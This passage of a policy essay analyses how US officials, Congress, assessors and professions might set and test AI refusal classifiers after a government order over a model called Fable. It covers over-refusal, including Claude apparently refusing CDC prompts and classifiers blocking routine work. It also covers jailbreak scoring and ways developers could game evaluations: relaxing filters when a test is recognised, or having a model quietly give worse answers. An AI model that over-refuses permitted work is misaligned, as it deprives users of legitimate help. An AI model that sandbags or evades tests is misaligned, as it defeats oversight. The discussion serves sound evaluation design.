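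The dispute is mainly about remote use. Inside the United States, the rules restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model by collecting its answers. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run, yet the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. That comparison is stronger for a German student in Boston than for a customer in Berlin, because the exemption covers only releases inside the country.

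Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The bill suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued the US government on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company had Canadian developers working from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and it argued that no export classification covers models in the cloud. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably gave Legion most of what it was asking for.

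A future challenger would also have to show that Commerce went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging agencies. Judges also tend to defer on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned. Anthropic brought a parallel challenge to the Pentagon's label in the federal appeals court in Washington, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess the defence secretary. Legion also sued in Washington, so any appeal would go to that court rather than the one in California.

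### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated the program as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and when the Commerce Department took over the controls, he also challenged its rules. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to share ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

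The case resembles Fable's in important ways. Commerce was using an earlier version of the same regulations, and its purpose was security, not censorship. The panel objected to the officials' open-ended discretion and the lack of adequate court review. In June the government likewise published no criteria. The August framework at least has a 30-day limit, but reports of its contents mention no appeal. EFF, which supported Bernstein, cites the encryption cases to argue that "code is speech", though it accepts that the real risks of AI may justify limited rules.

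Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than it sounds. The appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The Bernstein panel also relied on people reading source code to learn from one another, which they don't do with a model's weights. Fable's explanation of a software flaw is closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish, while a working exploit is closer to the DVD program.

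### Approval without a statute

The June executive order can't supply the missing legal authority, because a president can direct agencies to use the powers they have but can't give them new powers over private companies. The order also disclaimed mandatory licensing, and the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the export directive the preclearance regime that the order had ruled out.

Officials need little legal authority to test a model that a company volunteers and to give their opinion of its classifier, but they need a statute to punish a company for ignoring them. Export law is a poor fit for that purpose because it governs who may receive a technology. The Commerce Department could plausibly lift a valid control in return for safeguards against foreign hackers, but Fable's new classifier also interrupts programmers in the United States, whose use of the model isn't an export.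 A formal veto over refusals would therefore be vulnerable in court if it rested on export law alone. An informal arrangement would probably last longer, because a court has no order to strike down when a company agrees to a request.

Congress could solve the problem of authority by passing a law. The First Amendment would still apply to whatever officials did under it.

### From security to politics

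In May, before the executive order, Loesel (2026) predicted in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* how an approval system might change. Officials would first ask a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon. A later administration might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". The developer would be under pressure to comply with either request because it can't earn anything from a model before launch.

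Some evidence suggests the worry is realistic. The California judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions while citing national security, and the president had called it a "radical left, woke company" when he announced the measures. In July 2025 he had also ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard for ideological neutrality. That order covers only the government's own purchases, but it shows that the administration is interested in what models say about politics.

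Officials have also changed their demands about refusals to suit their own needs. In February they wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in June they wanted Fable to refuse more requests. In court, the government repeatedly complained about a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

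However, no public evidence shows that officials have asked a developer to change a model's political answers as a condition of release. The executive order's benchmarks concern only cyber operations. Loesel's main example is China, where he says a light registration system turned into political control. This is weak evidence of drift, because China's first rules for generative AI, in 2023, already required services to uphold socialist core values.

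US law gives better protection against a political condition than against a security one. An official who told a developer to make its model agree with federal policy would be suppressing a viewpoint, which courts almost never allow, and couldn't easily defend the demand as a rule about conduct. It would be hard to prove that the official had made the demand, but outsiders could see its effect by asking each new version of the model the same political questions and comparing the answers.

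## Who should choose the refusal standard

Congress could give officials clear authority over classifiers, but the law would still have to specify who chooses the subjects they cover, who decides which requests to refuse within each subject, and who decides how much error to tolerate. For Fable, Anthropic has made most of these choices, with some influence from officials. Legislators, independent assessors and the professions whose work the classifiers interrupt could each claim a role in these decisions too.

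### What each candidate is good at

| Candidate | What it knows best | Likely bias | Speed | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own classifier and its users' requests | Too little weight on harm to outsiders | Days or weeks | Customers, investors, courts |
| Executive agency | Secret intelligence, and weaknesses across several companies | Too little weight on wrongful blocks | Hours to stop a model, months to write a rule | The president, Congress, courts |
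| Legislature | What voters will accept | Whatever caused the latest alarm | Years | Voters |
| Independent assessors | How different companies' classifiers compare | Whatever pleases those who pay, admit or license them | Weeks | Their clients or a licensing agency |
| Affected professions | Which requests are routine, and what a block costs | More access for themselves | Months or years | Their members |

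Professionals can supply facts that neither developers nor officials have. Someone who responds to computer break-ins can tell which of two similar questions about malware is routine. But virologists might well choose to allow nearly all virology questions, and if they were wrong, other people would share the harm. Professionals can also be slow, as when experts took years to renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

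Legislators know the least about classifiers, but voters can remove legislators who make the standard too strict or too loose. This accountability matters because expertise can't settle how many students' questions a classifier may block to prevent one attack.

### Dividing the decision

Suppose a hospital's security team asks Fable to take apart the malware that has just locked its files. Congress might have decided that cyberattacks are serious enough to require a classifier. A panel of security professionals might have ruled that analysing captured malware is allowed but improving it isn't. An agency might have set the share of legitimate malware questions a classifier may block, using its own estimate of the harm from missing a malicious request and the panel's estimate of the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Anthropic would decide how to build the classifier, and an outside assessor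 would measure the result.

This arrangement gives each body the decision it knows most about, but the body that sets the tolerated error rate can undo the other's decision about which questions to allow. For example, a panel of virologists might allow questions about growing viruses for vaccines, and these might make up 2% of legitimate microbiology questions. If the agency lets developers block 5% of legitimate microbiology questions, a developer could block all of the vaccine questions and still comply. The error limits therefore have to apply separately to fairly narrow groups of users or tasks.

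Shared decisions also make it easy to pass the blame. The hospital's team could complain to Anthropic, which would blame the agency, which would blame the panel. A refusal notice could reduce this problem by stating whether the rules forbid the request or the classifier's result was uncertain.

### What the American proposals would do

OpenAI and its critics agree that companies shouldn't decide alone. In the June blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces and criticises, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

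Several bills would give the government such a role. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of these has become law.

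Outside Congress, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned November proposal, would have agencies publish hazard levels for models. The Center for American Progress focuses mainly on limiting officials' power over releases.

| Proposal | Who would test the safeguards | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
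| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes, and every advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Hazard-level framework | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not stated |
| Center for American Progress | Not stated | Yes, temporarily |

#### Testing the classifier

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, including how well their safeguards work, so the evaluation would cover classifiers. CAISI could recommend a stricter classifier. The developer could reject the recommendation and launch anyway, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. The evaluation requirement would begin only after CAISI had built enough expertise and capacity.

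The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this process would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. The blueprint does have one advantage for users, which is that an evaluator that can't block a launch can't demand needless refusals by threatening to. But if a filter let through requests for help with a pathogen, publishing the finding would do little to protect anyone.

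The proposals also disagree about who should run the tests. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet, and licensing would attract money and talent to develop them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to test their models itself, sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. For classifiers, I find the case for government testing stronger, because CAISI and its British counterpart have already found serious weaknesses in them, whereas tests for loss of control are much less mature.

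#### What counts as good enough

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds of injury and damage as New York's law. Licensed verifiers would apply this general formula to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

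The formula counts a model's benefits, so officials couldn't consider danger alone. But it is too weak to determine a threshold. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and each legitimate answer is worth $1. If each harmful request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion attack, L is $10,000. Without a classifier, the service would provide about $10 million in benefits a day and cause $1 million in expected harm, so it would pass. Yet the classifier in that example would prevent $990,000 of the expected harm while wrongly blocking about $50,000 worth of requests.

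A classifier that blocked half of all legitimate requests would pass too, because $5 million in benefits would remain. To find the right setting, a verifier has to check whether each further tightening prevents more harm than it causes.

Verifiers would also have a reason to prefer strict filters. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to correct it. None of the listed grounds for revoking a licence directly concerns filters that block too much.

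Under the hazard-level framework, agencies would publish the levels within six months, based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. A high level might require a classifier, but the framework doesn't mention classifiers or error rates. It also bars examiners from overseeing "content moderation or business decisions". It is hard to tell whether that rule covers a blocking threshold, which is a security measure that also determines which customers get answers.

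The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. For more than a year, officials might therefore be able to halt a model over its classifier without any standard for how good the classifier had to be. They did much the same in June, but the Act would give them clear authority from Congress to do it.

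#### Jailbreaks and later changes

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the Great American AI Act draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July text counts four things as incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it until somebody used it to do great harm. Anthropic has gone further by voluntarily promising to tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

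On cybersecurity, the bill fits Fable's classifier better than New York's law does. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon even when a person directs the attack, as long as the help isn't publicly available.

The bill also treats "substantial modifications" of a model as grounds for a new risk assessment. Its examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature, but not changing a classifier. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria, and would have to decide which of a developer's frequent classifier updates count as substantial.

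#### State laws and the courts

The Great American AI Act draft would override some state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that these could include existing state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines on subjects such as resistance to attack, which could cover jailbreaks.

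Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act instead call their federal rules a floor that states could raise. A floor is simple when a law limits only the harm a model may do. But if Congress also capped wrongful blocks, a state that demanded a higher catch rate might force developers to break the federal cap. Congress would then have to specify which limits a state could change.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily. It would require disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials did so, under any legal authority, and it suggests that Congress might be able to overrule them. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to disclose its June order, and Anthropic could have challenged it in court. The settlement is a harder case because officials could claim that they have restricted nothing if a company agrees to tighten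 its classifier. A disclosure law would need to cover requests to change what a model refuses, as well as orders to withdraw it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Independent assessors already work at two developers. In October Anthropic gave six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the METR staff to examiners stationed at banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

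In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

With enough access, an assessor could look up the blocking threshold, sample the blocked conversations and report how often the classifier wrongly blocks nurses or programmers, which outsiders can't measure reliably. But the assessor would need permission to study the question, and the company could redact the answer. When METR reported in November on how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A company could similarly argue that a list of the attacks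 its classifier misses would help attackers. That would often be a good reason to withhold the list, but it wouldn't justify hiding how often the classifier wrongly blocks nurses.

These assessors depend on the companies for access. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring every company to admit independent monitors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The federal examiners in the hazard-level framework would have full access without needing a company's goodwill, but they would probably fear being blamed for a missed attack, as other officials do.

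### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic disagreed in June about how serious Amazon's bypass was, and they had no common way to measure it. Anthropic then proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. The published facts about Amazon's technique suggest roughly these scores:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help well beyond what existing tools and other models offer | Very low, since every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration |
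| Breadth | One technique works for many offensive tasks or targets | Uncertain. It found several flaws but produced an exploit for only one |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs little skill or effort | Fairly low, since the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Anyone can easily obtain the technique | Possibly high, since asking for ordinary repairs is an obvious thing to try |

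Anthropic's June announcement doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and the method could change the result. If someone gave Amazon's technique 0 out of 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 3 for discoverability, the average would be 1.5, half the maximum, which makes the jailbreak look moderately serious, but multiplying the scores would give zero. Multiplication seems more accurate here, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new isn't dangerous, however many people know it.

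An agreed scale would at least have given officials a reason to ask whether GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. But they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, while its review of the evidence with the government and Amazon took about two weeks. A usable scale therefore needs a rule for the period before anyone has reliable scores. For example, officials could ask a developer to limit the affected capability to verified users for a few days, which would be much less disruptive than withdrawing the model.

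The scale also leaves out the harm a fix can do, such as when the July classifier interrupted ordinary coding. A complete procedure would compare the severity of a jailbreak with the number of legitimate requests the fix would block.

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It said in June that it expected the scale to change as partners commented. The more detailed draft includes worked examples such as Log4Shell. Anthropic also promised to start protecting against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

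#### Should companies write it?

Developers know how jailbreaks work and can test a new one quickly. They are sometimes willing to check one another, as Amazon did in June. A scale written by developers is probably better than none, and officials had none in June.

But all the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores. Capability gain is especially easy to understate, because a developer can choose which models to compare its own with. It could also give those models more attempts or more expert help until one produced the same result. The jailbreak would then score as harmless even if an ordinary attacker could get the result only from Fable.

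The Institute for Security and Technology warns that when companies shape the tests behind a law, the law can become an industry-run regime in practice. Its warning was about measuring how far AI speeds up its own development, but the same danger exists for jailbreaks. It recommends drawing on companies' expertise while publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final text to a public body. For this scale, CAISI could have developers and independent assessors score the same 20 jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores. If the developers' scores were consistently lower, CAISI would know which criteria to rewrite.

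### What the public should be told

SpeechMap wants companies to label every refusal clearly in all their products, with a reason and the name of the model that answered. It also wants them to publish refusal statistics by topic and model version. Above all, it wants the public to know what officials asked a company to change, who asked, under what authority and by what standard.

The security objection is that this information would also help attackers. A detailed reason for a refusal shows them what to rephrase, although a broad label such as "biology" reveals little. Statistics on narrow topics could reveal more. If refusals about one bacterium rose sharply overnight, the people running a weapons programme might infer that an intelligence agency had learned something about it. The government's request could reveal even more if it named the group officials were watching.

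SpeechMap answers that anyone can find the boundary by testing prompts, so secrecy hides only the negotiation. This is partly right, since SpeechMap itself maps boundaries this way. But testing takes effort and can get an attacker's account closed, and it doesn't reveal why officials wanted a change.

The government could do much of what SpeechMap wants despite this objection. It could immediately publish the name of the agency, its legal authority, the broad subject and the measured effect on wrongful blocks. It could show the sensitive details to a court or a congressional committee and publish them later. For the classifier that Anthropic added in July, the public would then have learned how many more debugging sessions it interrupted, which seems unlikely to have helped a hacker.

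### An illustrative two-sided standard

The following standard, whose numbers are invented, illustrates how different bodies could share the decision while limiting both kinds of error.

| Part | Illustrative rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Congress |
| The line | A published list of allowed and forbidden tasks, with examples | An agency, advised by panels from the affected professions |
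| Minimum catch rate | 99% of openly harmful requests and 90% of disguised ones | The agency |
| Maximum wrongful blocks | 0.5% for nurses, 0.5% for programmers, 2% for incident responders and 5% for verified vaccine researchers | The agency, after publishing its estimates of harm |
| Appeal | A reviewer outside the company answers within five working days | An independent appeals body |
| Expiry | The limits lapse after six months unless the agency renews them with new evidence | Congress sets the period |

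Developers would choose their own designs and thresholds, and independent assessors would run the tests.

If no available classifier could meet both limits, as may have been true when Fable 5 launched, the developer could either release the affected capability only to verified users or apply for a temporary exemption and publish the classifier's error rates. The exemption would matter most for a model that was very useful in other areas, as Fable was for people who never asked about biology.

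The agency would have to defend its numbers. If it raised the required catch rate from 99% to 99.5%, programmers or biologists could ask whether a missed request does $100,000 of harm, the amount that would justify the increase in the earlier example.

#### How developers could game it

A developer could pass the wrongful-block test by choosing easy questions, such as what a protein is. The professions should therefore supply the questions from their recent work, with private details removed. Specialists from a neighbouring field should check these questions, because the professions might be tempted to present dangerous requests as routine.

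A company might also recognise the test and relax its filter while it runs. Assessors could make this harder by sending the questions from ordinary-looking accounts over several weeks. They would also need a large number of questions, because a classifier that wrongly blocked 3% of incident responders' requests would pass a 2% limit about one time in five with 300 random questions, but less than one time in 1,000 with 3,000.

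It would be even easier for a developer to loosen the classifier and train the model itself to refuse or quietly give worse answers. The test should therefore count every refusal, whichever part of the system produced it, and compare the answers with those of the unfiltered model. If the system falls back to a weaker model that can't do the job, that should count as a block.

Incident responders who use agents would need a separate limit on interrupted jobs. If the classifier wrongly blocked the permitted 2% of requests, and each block were independent, a job of 50 requests would still have a 64% chance of being interrupted at least once.

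The 5% limit for vaccine researchers covers only those the developer has verified, so the developer could keep its refusal rate low by declining to verify anyone with difficult questions. Assessors should publish how many qualified applicants the developer rejects and how long the others wait for verification.

The catch rate is harder to protect, because attackers adapt and developers train against the attacks they expect. Assessors would need to invent new attacks for each test and give skilled people enough time to adapt. Even then, a catch rate measured against the attackers they hired might not hold for later ones.

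#### Appeals, officials and the expiry date

Attackers could use appeals to learn what the classifier blocks, or to get a dangerous answer it had blocked. The appeals body could limit this by checking who was appealing and by ordering corrections to the classifier without supplying the blocked answer. This would give little immediate help to a user with urgent work, but the correction would help others with similar requests. The reviewer would have to read the conversation, so someone with confidential client data might reasonably decide not to appeal.

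Officials could also cheat, for example by giving harder questions to a company they disliked. Every developer's questions should come from the same pool, assessors should check the selection, and courts should be able to hear complaints. Congress would already have set the list of subjects in public, so the government should not be able to add political ones through the secret test.

If the limits lapsed at the end of the six months, a developer that wanted a weaker filter could delay the new tests until then. If they continued automatically, an agency that feared blame could leave old restrictions in place by doing nothing. One compromise would be to give the agency a single 30-day extension if the developer caused the delay, and let the limits lapse if the agency did. Each side would then have a reason to blame the other for missing the date, so the assessors would need to keep a public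 record of who delivered what and when.
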